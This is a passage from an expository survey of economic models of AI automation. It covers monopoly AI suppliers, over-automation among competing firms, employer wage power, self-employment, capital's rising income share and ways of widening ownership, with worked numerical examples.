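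Suppose the old method cost $10 a unit before AI and costs $9 now that displaced workers accept lower wages. Skilled work costs $2 a unit, each firm has a fixed cost of $80, and *σ* is 2. The monopolist can then charge up to $7 a unit without an access fee, or up to $5.20 a unit with an access fee of $20.

The effect on the whole country is the product of three ratios:

welfare with AI/welfare before = (old unit cost/new unit cost)^*α* × (*F*/(*F* + *φ*))^(*α*/(*σ* − 1)) × (income with AI/income before)

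*α* is the share of spending that goes to the AI-using industries. The first ratio measures the benefit of lower production costs, the second the loss of variety when access fees leave room for fewer firms, and the third the change in national income. The table sets *α* to one half and holds income and post-adoption wages constant.

| Supplier's charges | Unit cost | Firms that survive | Cost ratio | Variety ratio | Product of the two |
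|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive supplier: $1 a unit | $3.00 | 100% | 1.83 | 1.00 | 1.83 |
| Monopolist: $7 a unit | $9.00 | 100% | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Monopolist: $5.20 a unit and $20 for access | $7.20 | 80% | 1.18 | 0.89 | 1.05 |
| Monopolist with usage fee capped at $3: $64 for access | $5.00 | 56% | 1.41 | 0.75 | 1.05 |

A competitive supplier would raise welfare by 83% before any change in income, while a monopolist would raise it by 5%, however it divides its charges between access and usage fees. In textbook pricing, a fixed access fee does little harm because it does not affect the cost of the next unit, but in this model it drives firms out of the market. Capping the usage fee at $3 makes each unit cheaper, but the monopolist can then raise its access fee from $20 to $64, and the resulting loss of variety cancels the benefit. Athey and Scott Morton therefore argue that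 a regulator has to control both fees.

Even the remaining 5% exists only because displaced workers' lower wages cut the cost of the old method from $10 to $9. Both fees also go abroad. If the fees and lower wages reduce national income by more than about 5%, the country is worse off than it was without AI.

The "double harm" is that displaced workers first lose their jobs to a machine, then pay more for goods when the fee for using it rises. In ordinary models, a more expensive machine helps these workers because firms hire some of them back. In this model, adoption is all or nothing, so a slightly higher fee raises prices without bringing back any jobs.

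The second loss is not inevitable. If the remaining industries need skilled and unskilled workers in nearly fixed proportions, higher fees can hurt unskilled workers less or even benefit them. In that case, higher fees also shrink national income faster, so the monopolist may charge less than the most that firms would accept.

Athey and Scott Morton suggest that the model may also approximate a country with its own AI companies if those companies' profits do not reach most of the population. They warn that a country can become more dependent over time, because once it has lost the skills and supply chains behind the old method, going back costs more and the supplier can raise its fees.

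### A monopolist that slows automation down

In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026), expensive AI protects the workers it could replace. In this model, people build the AI, firms can replace workers gradually, and workers fall into three groups. AI can do the work of the first group, such as routine coders and translators. The second, such as engineers, builds AI and also does other work. The third, which includes nurses and managers, neither builds AI nor can be replaced by it, and earns a constant share of output.

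As long as firms use both AI and replaceable workers for the same tasks, each of these workers earns exactly what the equivalent AI costs. Under competition, better AI therefore lowers their wages, and it raises the wages of the people who build AI faster than it raises output. A monopolist makes less AI and charges more for it, which keeps replaceable workers' wages higher than they would be under competition.

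The next table uses the settings from Jackson and Kanik's charts and, like their analysis of monopoly, leaves out the third group. The other two groups are equal in size, and only builders make AI. AI is four times as productive as it was when firms first found it worth adopting.

| | Before AI | Competitive AI | Monopoly AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| Replaceable workers' wages | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
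| Builders' wages | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Monopolist's profit | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

Monopoly reduces output by 0.06, but replaceable workers lose 0.15 instead of the 0.25 they would lose under competition. The monopolist's profit is 0.12, so taxing away all of it would not make up the workers' loss. Earlier, when AI is 1.5 times as productive as at the start of adoption, the profit covers only about a fifth of the loss. It covers the full loss once productivity reaches about 5.9 times the starting level. Early profits are tiny because the monopolist sells little AI at a thin margin, while the fall in wages affects every replaceable worker at once.

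A government that wanted to compensate these workers early on would also have to tax the builders. Under competition, a 25% tax on builders' wages would bring replaceable workers back to 0.50 and leave the builders with 0.75, well above what they earned before AI. The rate needed to compensate workers is highest at this level of productivity and falls to 19% when AI is sixteen times as productive as at the start. Paying both groups equally would require a rate that rises from 37.5% to 47% over the same range.

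Under monopoly, builders who paid for the same guarantee would keep only 0.57. Adding the monopolist's whole profit would raise this to 0.69, still less than 0.75 because the monopolist produces less. Jackson and Kanik therefore prefer to restore competition and then redistribute. A partial profit tax does not change how much the monopolist produces. Jackson and Kanik assume that a 100% tax would lead it to produce the competitive amount, but a company that keeps none of its profit has no particular reason to choose that amount. A price cap looks safer, provided the regulator knows the competitive price.

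In the model, the ratio of builders' wages to replaceable workers' wages during the transition depends only on the technology, not on how many people are in each group. Retraining translators as engineers therefore lets more people earn the higher wage but does not narrow the wage gap.

These tax results rest on two generous assumptions: that people work just as much however heavily the government taxes them, and that AI needs human builders. Under near-total automation, few people would be builders. Jackson and Kanik point out that the owners of other scarce inputs, such as computing equipment, energy and land, would gain in the same way, so a government would have to tax those owners instead.

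### Why the two papers disagree about displaced workers

Both papers find that monopoly reduces the total gain from AI. They reach different conclusions about displaced workers mainly because they treat the way firms adopt AI differently. If a firm can swap a few translators for AI or back again each month, a higher AI price saves some of their jobs and supports their pay. But a firm that has closed its whole translation department will not reopen it because AI fees rise by 5%.

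The effects also depend on whether the profits stay in the country. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, the profits go abroad, which lowers national income and leaves the government with no profits to tax. In Jackson and Kanik's model, they stay, so the government can give some of them to the people who lost wages.

Gradual replacement probably better describes the next few years, while firms are still trying out AI task by task. The all-or-nothing case seems closer to near-total automation, when firms would have designed factories and offices without room for people. Whether profits leave a country depends on whether it has a leading AI developer. Most countries don't, so they look more like Athey and Scott Morton's importer.

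### How better automation could reduce output

The monopolist in Jackson and Kanik's model slows the growth of output. Barkan (2024) describes an economy in which output falls as machines improve (*Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?*).

One firm is the only seller and employer. It has 50 units of capital, which it can combine with workers or run automatically. People own no capital, and nobody will work for a wage below 2. At first the firm employs about 20 units of labour, produces about 100 units of output and pays about 45 in wages, leaving 55 to cover capital and profit. Automation makes no difference until a unit of capital running automatically can produce about 1 unit of output. When it can produce 1.2, the firm does best by dismissing all its workers. Output drops to 60, but the firm keeps all of it because it pays no wages.

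That is a 40% fall, compared with the 30% Barkan gives for the United States in the Great Depression. Output passes its old level once automated capital is productive enough to make 2 units. Until then, redistribution cannot make everyone as well off as before, because there is less to share. Barkan suggests that requiring the firm to support the people it dismisses might delay the switch until output no longer falls.

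The wage floor and the fixed stock of capital cause most of the fall in output. Barkan blames the lack of competition, which is doubtful because the same equations give a fall of about 45% when many firms compete for the same workers and capital. Once automated capital can produce 1.2 units, a worker adds slightly less than 2 to output, and nobody will work for less than 2. If people accepted any wage, as most models assume, competing firms would keep them on and output would not fall.

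How much the fall in output harms people also depends on why they refuse low wages. If they prefer free time, their loss is smaller than the fall in output, but if the wage is too low to live on, a case Barkan also considers, the result is a catastrophe.

Sachs, Benzell and Lagarda, in *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization*, find that more productive robots raise output for a time but can lower wages and consumption in the long run by reducing the demand for labour. In Barkan's model, by contrast, the slump comes first and further progress ends it.

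### Why competing firms might automate too much

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that more competition makes things worse. When a firm replaces a worker with AI, it keeps the whole saving. The worker then spends less, but most of that spending would have gone to other firms. Each firm therefore bears only a small part of the lost demand its layoffs cause.

The model has *N* identical firms in one industry. Automating a task saves *s*, the wage minus the cost of AI. The displaced worker recovers a fraction *η* of the lost wage *w* from a new job or public support, and workers spend a fraction *λ* of their income on the industry's product. Each automated task therefore costs the industry sales of

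*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*

Tasks also become harder to automate as a firm goes on, at a rate *k*. Each firm automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks. The share that would maximise the firms' combined profit is (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*, so the gap between them is

*ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*

In the paper's example, AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income on the product, and displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay. If the wage is $100, each automated task saves $70 and costs the industry $35 in sales. With *k* at $100, it would be jointly best to automate 35% of tasks. A monopolist would automate that share because it would bear the whole loss of sales. Two firms would automate 52.5%, seven would automate 65%, and a very large number would automate 70%, twice the jointly best share.

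Firms can understand all this and still be unable to stop automating. Suppose AI costs $70 instead, and automation involves no other costs. Replacing a worker saves a firm $30 but removes $35 of sales, spread equally across seven firms. The firm that automates bears only $5 of that loss, so it gains $25 whether or not the others automate. If all seven automate, each is $5 worse off per task. An agreement not to automate would not last, because every firm would profit by breaking it.

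Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated task would fully correct the problem. The right tax is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*), or $30 in the main example with seven firms. A tax on profits would not help, because it takes the same percentage whatever the firm decides. Retraining and giving workers shares in firms would only partly correct the problem. The tax on automated tasks would be hard to apply, since the government would need to know how many tasks each firm has automated, and firms might move the work abroad.

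The advice from the other models is nearly the opposite. Caselli and Manning argue that governments can compensate losers by taxing only the workers who gain, without taxing robots. Jackson and Kanik also prefer taxes on income to taxes on AI production, which would slow AI adoption. Neither model includes the lost sales that drive the layoff trap.

### Testing the layoff trap

The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's product. This assumption has little effect on the result: if owners spent half their profits on the product, as workers do with their wages, seven firms would automate 61% of tasks instead of 65%. The effect of modelling only one industry is harder to judge. Owners may spend their profits on other industries' products or on new machines, which creates demand there. But layoffs in other industries would also reduce demand in this one,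 so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think a single-industry model understates the problem.

The assumption of fixed output matters much more. When customers spend less in the model, firms sell the same quantity at a lower price, so the "destroyed" demand is partly a price cut for everyone who still has an income. With seven firms and the settings from the paper's welfare charts, moving from the jointly best level of automation to the competitive one lowers owners' profits by about 4.5%, workers' income by 28% and the price by about 6%. An owner who spent the profit on this product could buy slightly more than before, while workers could buy about 23% less.

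The claim that over-automation harms both workers and owners thus depends on measuring owners' income in money instead of goods. Workers are still harmed when owners' income is measured in goods. The benchmark also maximises firms' combined profit, which resembles the aim of a cartel, so competition is expected to fall short of it. In the coat example, more sellers meant that buyers received more of the saving from automation through lower prices. Under this benchmark, the same fall in price counts only as lost revenue.

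In the paper's extensions, the gap remains even when output can vary. If AI produces more per task than a person, the gap widens because each firm also automates to take customers from its rivals. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure of welfare then understates what people gain from lower prices. Falling wages can close the gap by making automation pointless, but only if they fall to little more than the cost of the AI that would replace workers.

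Government support for displaced workers could shrink the problem. If they recovered 65% of their lost pay instead of 30%, the loss of sales per task would halve to $17.50. With many firms, automation would stay at 70%, but the jointly best level would rise to 52.5%. If workers recovered all their lost pay, the gap between the two levels would disappear.

A universal basic income does not narrow the gap in the model, because people receive it whether or not they lose their jobs. The only published reply on this point so far seems to be Scott's *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*. Scott, who founded an organisation that promotes basic income, accepts the paper's core idea but thinks it is wrong about basic income. The paper says its result does not cover every design. A payment that rose automatically as automation reduced wages would replace part of each lost wage, so it would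 work more like the targeted support that does narrow the gap.

There is no direct evidence yet that the trap exists. The clearest sign would be falling profits during mass layoffs, particularly in industries with many small firms and very capable AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say layoffs are not yet large enough for this to show, and suggest watching customer support, software services and banks' back offices.

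The main results depend on the following assumptions.

| Model | Competition | Other important assumptions | Wages | Output or welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caselli and Manning | Perfect everywhere | Constant interest rate; people remain scarce | Average rises if investment goods do not become relatively dearer | Output rises |
| Athey and Scott Morton | One foreign AI supplier | All-or-nothing adoption; profits leave the country | Displaced workers can lose from cheap AI and again from higher fees | Welfare can fall below its level before AI |
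| Jackson and Kanik | One domestic AI supplier | Gradual adoption; people build AI; profits are taxable | Replaceable workers lose less than under competition | Output rises, but less than under competition |
| Barkan | One seller and employer | Fixed capital; nobody works below a minimum wage | Workers lose all their wages | Output falls by about 40%, then recovers |
| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Several firms using AI | One industry; fixed output; owners spend little on its product | More competition means more layoffs | Combined profit falls in money terms; output stays the same |

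## Employer power when employers and jobs are few

Most models of automation assume that firms compete for workers, so pay roughly matches what one more worker adds to a firm's sales. An employer with few rivals can pay less than that. Economists call this employer power, or monopsony, a term that dates from Joan Robinson's *The Economics of Imperfect Competition* (1933).

### How an employer with few rivals sets pay

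Suppose a warehouse employs 100 people at $20 an hour and has to raise everyone's wage to attract more. If a 1% raise brings in 4% more workers, hiring four people costs about $80 an hour for the newcomers and another $20 in raises for the existing staff. Each newcomer therefore costs about $25. The warehouse stops hiring once an extra worker would add less than $25 an hour to its income, so it pays 80% of what that worker is worth to it. The general rule is

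wage = value of the worker's extra output × *e*/(1 + *e*)

where *e* is the percentage of its workforce that a firm loses if it cuts pay by 1%. The warehouse has an *e* of 4. If *e* were 1, the same raise would bring in only one more person, who would cost about $40 an hour, and the wage would be 50% of the worker's value to the firm. Under perfect competition, *e* is infinite and workers earn their full value.

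Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), in *Monopsony Makes it Big*, give three reasons why workers may stay after a pay cut. There may be few other employers, other jobs may be less convenient or pleasant, and they may not know which firms are hiring. Caldwell, Dube and Naidu think differences between jobs are probably the main reason, so a firm can have power over its staff even in a large city.

In a simple model, a firm's *e* is the *e* of the whole local market divided by the firm's share of local jobs. Suppose 1% of a town's workers would give up work altogether if every employer cut pay by 1%. A sole employer then has an *e* of 1 and pays workers 50% of what they are worth to it. If four equal firms share the jobs, each has an *e* of 4 and pays 80%.

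### What studies of pay show

Caldwell and her co-authors collected 73 studies that estimate *e*. The median is 1.9, which by the formula means workers are paid about 66% of their value to the firm. The cleanest evidence comes from experiments that vary pay at random. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, researchers offered people between 5 and 15 cents for each image they labelled. Higher offers attracted so few extra workers that *e* was only about 0.1, although the site lists many other tasks. In experiments with Uber, drivers who could also work for its rival Lyft responded more strongly to changes in pay than drivers who could not.

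Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein (2022), in *Monopsony in the US Labor Market*, used records from American factories to measure more directly the gap between what workers add and what they earn. They estimated each factory's markup from its use of materials, then attributed any remaining gap to employer power. In the average factory, workers earned 65 cents of each extra dollar they brought in. The gap narrowed between the late 1970s and the early 2000s, then widened sharply.

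Kirov and Traina (2023), in *Labor Market Power and Technological Change in US Manufacturing*, used similar data but found a steep long-term rise in employer power. They estimate that factory workers' pay equalled the value an extra worker added in 1972, but only half of that value in 2014. The gap opened because that value grew faster than wages, not because wage growth slowed. It was associated with information technology and signs of automation, and it did not grow faster where fewer firms did the hiring.

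That result would be worrying for an automated economy, but it may partly reflect a measurement problem. Caldwell and her co-authors warn that technology that changes how a factory combines people and machines can bias estimates of what an extra worker adds. Both factory studies find that the gap was large by 2014, but they differ on how it reached that level.

They do agree that the number of local employers is a poor guide to employer power in manufacturing. *Monopsony in the U.S. Labor Market* (Hershbein, Macaluso and Yeh, 2019), an earlier version of the first study, reported that local employment concentration had declined since the late 1970s and did not start rising when the pay gap began to widen.

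Across a wider range of jobs, pay tends to be lower where there are fewer employers. In *Labor Market Concentration*, Azar, Marinescu and Steinbaum (2022) studied job adverts for 26 occupations in more than 8,000 local markets. Each market was one occupation in one area, such as accountants in a city and the towns around it. The average market was as concentrated as one with 3.2 employers of equal size. In a simple comparison, advertised pay was 5% lower in a market with fairly high concentration (the 75th percentile) than in one with fairly low concentration (the 25th).

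A weak local economy can cause both low pay and few employers, so the researchers also predicted local concentration from how many firms were hiring for the same occupation elsewhere. This raised the estimate to 17%. Their data came from a single job site, where only about a fifth of adverts gave a wage. The effect shrank when they compared jobs with the same title.

Most other estimates are much smaller. Zwysen (2024), in *Monopsony and non-competitive labour markets*, combined 338 estimates from 22 studies and found that 10% more concentration goes with 0.2% lower wages. The effect is about four times as large outside Europe as in Europe, perhaps because union agreements set pay for more workers there.

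Suppose a town's four equal-sized employers merge into one. Pay would fall by about 3% based on Zwysen's average, about 16% based on the higher estimate by Azar and colleagues, and nearly 38% in the simple model above, where it drops from 80% to 50% of workers' value. None of these figures is a reliable forecast, because few towns have gone through such a large change, and Zwysen notes that the effect seems to be stronger in very concentrated markets.

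Mergers provide better evidence of cause and effect. *Employer Consolidation and Wages* (Prager and Schmitt, 2019) compares hospital pay in American areas with and without mergers between 2000 and 2010. Where a merger was among the 25% that raised local concentration most, nursing and pharmacy staff earned 6.3% less over the next four years than they would have without it, and skilled office staff earned 4.1% less. Cafeteria and laundry workers, who could easily do the same work outside hospitals, had no measurable loss of pay.

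Mergers between hospitals in different areas had no such effect, which suggests that the loss of a local rival caused the slower wage growth. The effect was also weaker where unions were strong. Prager and Schmitt found no sign that the merged hospitals employed fewer people, although in the textbook model an employer with power over wages holds down pay by hiring less. Microeconomic Insights' *Competitive labor markets boost wage growth* offers another explanation, that workers with fewer employers to choose from lose bargaining power, so their pay can fall without any loss of jobs.

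### Power that employers do not use

Firms seem to use only part of their power. Sokolova and Sorensen (2020), in *Monopsony in Labor Markets*, compared 1,320 estimates of *e* from 53 studies. Most of these studies measured how the number of workers changes with pay, and their median of 1.4 implies that a firm could pay workers only 58% of their value. Others measured how pay changes with the number of workers a firm employs, and their median of about 14 implies that workers earn 93% of their value.

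In the published version, Sokolova and Sorensen (2021) suggest that institutions such as minimum wages and union contracts may keep firms from using much of their power. Part of the gap also comes from weak methods, since it is smaller in studies that better separate cause from effect. *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (Fernández Salguero, 2025) reports that Sokolova and Sorensen's best estimate, after correcting for selective publication, is about 7.1. At that level, firms could pay workers 12% less than the workers are worth to them.

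Employers also have reasons not to pay as little as they could. Workers who feel underpaid may put in less effort, and many quit when close colleagues earn more than they do. Some national chains pay the same wage everywhere, including in towns where they could pay less.

This restraint can disappear when management changes. In research described by Caldwell and colleagues, Acemoglu, He and Le Maire found that wages at American and Danish companies fell and profits rose after managers with business degrees took over, although productivity did not change. The earlier managers had apparently chosen not to use power their companies already had. Software could have a similar effect if it predicted how little each person would accept and set pay accordingly. But it could also help rival firms find and recruit those people. Caldwell and colleagues are cautious about such predictions, because economists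 once expected the internet to make changing jobs almost effortless.

### Company towns

The coal towns of Appalachia are the best-known American case of dependence on one company. A Bureau of Labor Statistics article describes small, remote towns in the 19th and early 20th centuries where one company provided the jobs, housing, food and policing. One historian called them "exploitationvilles". A company that was employer, landlord and shopkeeper could take money from a miner through lower wages, higher rent or higher store prices. A $5 increase in monthly rent left a miner as badly off as a $5 cut in monthly pay.

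The economic historian Price Fishback found less exploitation than this reputation suggests. In *Did Coal Miners "Owe Their Souls to the Company Store"?* (1986), he argued that company stores often charged about the same as nearby independent shops, and that most miners were not permanently in debt to them. Because many mines competed for workers and miners moved often, a company with an expensive store had to pay higher wages or lose its miners. William Boal similarly found in *Testing for Employer Monopsony in Turn-of-the-Century Coal Mining* (1995) that West Virginia mines had only modest power over wages, and less once miners had time to move.

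Company housing gave mine owners power over workers during disputes, because miners who went on strike could lose their homes as well as their wages. In the Paint Creek strike of 1912, West Virginia mining companies evicted strikers and their families, many of whom spent the winter in tents.

Miners could protect themselves from an employer's power by moving to the next valley, where another mine needed workers. Near-total automation would weaken that protection even if hundreds of companies remained, because few of them would need workers.

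### Underpaid workers and unneeded workers

Employers have power over workers only when they profit from their work. Suppose a worker adds $30 an hour to a firm's income and, with an *e* of 1, earns $15. The firm loses $15 an hour if this worker leaves. Now suppose a machine can do the job equally well for $2 an hour. No firm will pay a person more than $2 an hour to do it, and a firm that already uses the machine loses nothing if the person leaves.

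| | Underpaid worker | Worker whom a $2 machine can replace |
|---|---|---|
| Most that an hour of work is worth to a firm | $30 | $2 |
| Pay | $15 | $2 or less |
| Firm's loss for each hour if the worker quits | $15 | Nothing |
| Effect of many more employers | Pay rises towards $30 | Pay stays at or below $2 |
| Effect of a $20 minimum wage | Pay rises to $20 and the job survives | The job disappears |

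The second worker is poorer, but not because of employer power in the textbook sense. A company with no staff cannot underpay anyone, though it may still have power over people who buy its products or live on payments it funds. Antitrust action that made employers compete more for workers would help the first worker but do almost nothing for the second.

Strikes and resignations work by depriving a firm of labour it needs. In October 2024, dockworkers on the American east and gulf coasts stopped work for three days and won a 62% raise over six years. The ports could not run without them, and the union later negotiated limits on automation. If machines could have replaced the strikers immediately for $20 an hour, the ports would have had no financial reason to pay the dockworkers more than that, even if each hour of their labour brought in far more.

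Automation would probably weaken some groups' bargaining position faster than others'. The last few technicians who can restart a stalled factory could demand very high pay, because a short strike would stop all the machines. Their advantage would last only until machines could do that job too. Imas and colleagues note that human skill earns a premium because it is scarce, while a company can copy an AI's skill for the cost of computing.

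Before that point, a worker could be both less valuable to firms and more underpaid. Suppose cheaper machines reduce the value of an hour's work from $30 to $20, and three of a town's four equal employers close. In the simple model, *e* falls from 4 to 1 and pay falls from $24 to $10. If all four employers had stayed open, pay would have fallen only to $16, so the machines account for $8 of the loss and the closures for $6. At this stage, more competition for workers could still raise wages considerably.

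Unemployment also weakens the bargaining position of people who still have jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research by David Blanchflower and Andrew Oswald, who studied more than a dozen countries and found that wages were lower where unemployment was higher. Blanchflower and Oswald's usual estimate implies that pay is about 7% lower where unemployment is twice as high. Lower wages can also protect jobs by slowing further automation, but the workers who keep those jobs are paid less.

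Caldwell and colleagues report that in recessions, workers are less likely to quit and their decisions to leave depend less on pay. The opposite happened in the United States after the pandemic, when employers competed hard for staff and wages rose fastest for the lowest-paid workers. Widespread automation could make the conditions of a recession permanent for many workers, even while output grew.

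### Self-employment as a way out

People may be able to avoid both problems if AI helps them work for themselves. Suppose a bookkeeper is worth $30 an hour to an accounting firm but earns $20. If cheap AI tools let the bookkeeper earn $28 an hour alone, the firm has to offer about that much or lose them. People who stay at their firms would gain too, because their employers would know they could leave.

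American data on new businesses do not yet show that AI has made self-employment much easier. According to the Census Bureau, applications to start a business rose from about 3.5 million in 2019 to 5.5 million in 2023, but most of the increase came in 2020 and 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. An application is only a request for a tax number, and most applicants never hire anyone. In 2022, the United States had about 30 million businesses without employees. Their sales averaged less than $60,000 a year before expenses, though many were side jobs. The small teams at AI start-ups mainly show that founders need fewer employees, not that self-employment has become easier.

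Experimental evidence suggests that AI helps some business owners much more than others. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser based on GPT-4. The adviser made no clear difference on average, but businesses that had been doing well improved by about 15%, while weaker ones did about 8% worse. Current models would probably give better advice, but the study shows that access to AI does not by itself make someone good at running a business.

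Customers can also use AI instead of hiring a self-employed person. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that after the release of ChatGPT, freelancers on the website Upwork in the most affected occupations, such as writing and editing, got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. These were early effects of a much weaker model than those available now. In the bookkeeper's case, a shop that can run the same AI itself may need neither the accounting firm nor the bookkeeper.

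Leaving an employer also does not end dependence on large companies. A self-employed bookkeeper may rent AI from one company and find customers through another, and either can raise its fees. The Mechanical Turk experiment shows that even people who choose their own tasks and hours can have little bargaining power.

Whether AI helps someone work alone depends largely on what it still does badly. In an example by Imas and colleagues, a coder who is poor at writing produces 3.6 units alone. By the formula in their example, the coder would produce about 24 units with one copy of an AI that writes as well as a human specialist but codes poorly, which would be an excellent basis for a one-person business. If the AI also codes as well as the coder, the pair's output rises to about 31 units, but two copies of the AI produce about 44. To compete with the second copy, the coder would have to work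 for less than it costs.

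## Living without a wage: cheap goods, ownership and transfers

People whose work nobody will pay for can live on income from property, payments from a government or fund, or the wages of a family member. Cheap goods make each of these incomes go further. How much further depends on what a household buys, and especially on its housing costs.

### How far prices would have to fall

Suppose a household earns $60,000 a year and spends all of it, 35% on housing and 65% on everything else. Automation then makes everything except housing 80% cheaper. Housing still costs $21,000, because building land stays scarce, while the cost of everything else drops from $39,000 to $7,800. The same basket now costs $28,800, or 48% of what it did before. A household that loses more than 52% of its income can no longer afford that basket, though it could offset a little of the loss by moving somewhere smaller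 and buying more of the cheap goods.

If housing takes a share *h* of the budget and other prices fall by a fraction *d*, the old basket costs

*h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *d*)

of its former price.

| Fall in prices other than housing | Cost of the old basket | Largest income loss the household can absorb |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67.5% | 32.5% |
| 80% | 48% | 52% |
| 95% | 38% | 62% |
| 100% | 35% | 65% |

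A household that spends 35% of its income on housing would be worse off if it lost more than 65% of its income, even if everything else were free. If the price of everything except housing fell by 80%, the household's basket would cost 48% of its old price. If rich buyers also bid up the cost of housing by half, the basket would cost 65.5%.

### Why income could shift to owners

In December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel set off a long argument about who would receive the income in such an economy. They started from Thomas Piketty's argument in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow because rich people save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because machines needed workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so adding machines lowered the return on capital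 and raised wages.

Robots that need no workers would remove this brake. An extra robot would earn nearly as much as the last one, and its owner could spend the income on more robots. Suppose workers at first receive $60 of every $100 of output and owners receive $40. If total wages stay the same and owners' income grows by 10% a year, owners receive 82% of all income after twenty years and 97% after forty.

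Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before taxes and benefits, 0.75 for wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. If all income came from capital and every kind of wealth earned the same return, the American figure for income would rise to 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect American income inequality to rise above 0.75, because about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in real estate, and ordinary houses don't help make robots.

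The best returns may also go to people who can buy into companies before they are listed on a stock exchange. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Much of a modern firm's value lies in technology that outsiders can't easily judge and the firm would rather not make public. Small investors therefore offer less for its shares than large ones who can investigate it. If a few people owned nearly all wealth, companies would have even less reason to seek money from everyone else.

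Other research supports the idea that private investments have widened the gap. Gocmen, Martínez-Toledano and Mittal (2026), in *Private Capital Markets and Inequality*, attribute 26% of the growth in the wealth share of the richest 0.5% of Americans between 2010 and 2022 to their unusually high returns on young companies. *Private Innovation and Wealth Inequality* (2026) attributes half to two-thirds of the rise in the top 1%'s share since 1979 to exclusive access to the gains from private firms' innovations. Both figures depend on the models used to simulate what would have happened without these advantages.

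Opening private markets to everyone might still do little for ordinary savers. In *Democratizing Private Markets*, Pastor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2026) find that it would make small investors better off, "but barely", even if they faced no extra costs, mainly because the private market is too small to matter much to them. The gain could grow if privately held firms came to own most of the machines, but people without savings would still have nothing to invest.

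### Would it happen, and would it matter?

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that capital would ever receive all income. Investors add machines only while the return covers depreciation plus perhaps 3–5% a year to compensate them for waiting. Rapid progress raises depreciation by making last year's equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year, investors need a return of about 33% to keep adding machines, no matter how many already exist. Once the return drops below that, they stop adding to the stock, and the owners' share of income might settle at 70% or 80%.

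This is a good argument against a capital share of exactly 100%, but a share of 80% would already make property the main source of income. The share is also a poor measure of how people who live on wages would fare. If labour's share fell from 60% to 20% while output grew fivefold, total wages would rise by two-thirds. A better measure is how many people can still sell their work at all.

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the analyst Ben Thompson asks why it would matter who owned the robots "if every material desire is already met". But even if robots could make everything for everyone, they would make it only for people who could pay. Thompson's argument about work is better. Farming employed 81% of Americans in 1810 and about 1% two centuries later, and people found jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined. He expects people to keep paying for art, company and entertainment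 because a person provides them. Some surely would, but they would need money to do so, and in podcasting and art a few people earn most of the money.

In *Dos Capital*, on the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises but finds the premises absurd. Trammell and Patel assume that people keep control of AI systems far more capable than themselves, and that everyone continues to respect human property. Thompson has the same doubt. Mowshowitz argues that if AI systems could own property, they would end up with most of it, and the distribution among people would be a minor issue.

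Within those premises, he cares less about inequality than about whether people without capital can survive. They would need transfers, and he thinks a very small tax would pay for them. The arithmetic works if output grows enough. The household's old standard of living cost $60,000 a year, or $24,000 a person at the average American household size of 2.5. Giving everyone $24,000 would take about 27% of present American output. If output were ten times as large, it would take only 2.7%, and the obstacle would be political.

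### Who receives a monopoly's profit

Ownership also changes how a high price affects people. Suppose a hundred people each buy a coat for $55 from a sole seller that spends $10 to make each one. Ignoring fixed costs, the seller makes $4,500, and it pays all of this to its shareholders. If the hundred buyers own the seller in equal shares, each gets the $45 markup back, so the coat costs them $10 on net.

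Dividing the same profit according to actual share ownership gives a very different result. The next table does this, using Trammell and Patel's figures for how listed shares were distributed among American households in 2023.

| Group, out of 100 people | Share of listed shares | Dividend per person | Price of the coat minus the dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1 | 54% | $2,430 | −$2,375 |
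| Next 9 | 39% | $195 | −$140 |
| Next 40 | 6% | $6.75 | $48.25 |
| Poorest 50 | 1% | $0.90 | $54.10 |

Income is less concentrated than shareholdings. The top fifth of American households received 52% of all income in 2024, according to a speech published by the BIS, an organisation of central banks. By Meade's formula, income would become about as concentrated as shareholdings if dividends replaced wages.

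Monopoly would still do harm even if everyone owned an equal share of the firm. When a coat that costs $10 to make sells for $55, people who would gladly pay $30 go without, and no dividend makes up for those lost sales. People who need more coats than average would also subsidise people who need fewer, and everyone would still depend on one supplier.

### Shares, funds, taxes and free services

Giving people shares is the most direct way to widen ownership, but employee shares don't help people who have no employer. *Ownership When AI Robots Do More of the Work* reviews ways for employees to own part of their firm, and notes that citizens would also need a stake in business generally, through pension funds, mutual funds and sovereign wealth funds.

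The household would need to own a lot of shares to live on the returns. At a return of 4% a year, it would need $720,000 of shares to produce the $28,800 it needs after prices fall. At 20%, which is possible if automation makes capital much more productive, $144,000 would be enough. A 2025 American law provides $1,000 for an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At 7% a year, that grows to about $3,400 by the time the child is 18.

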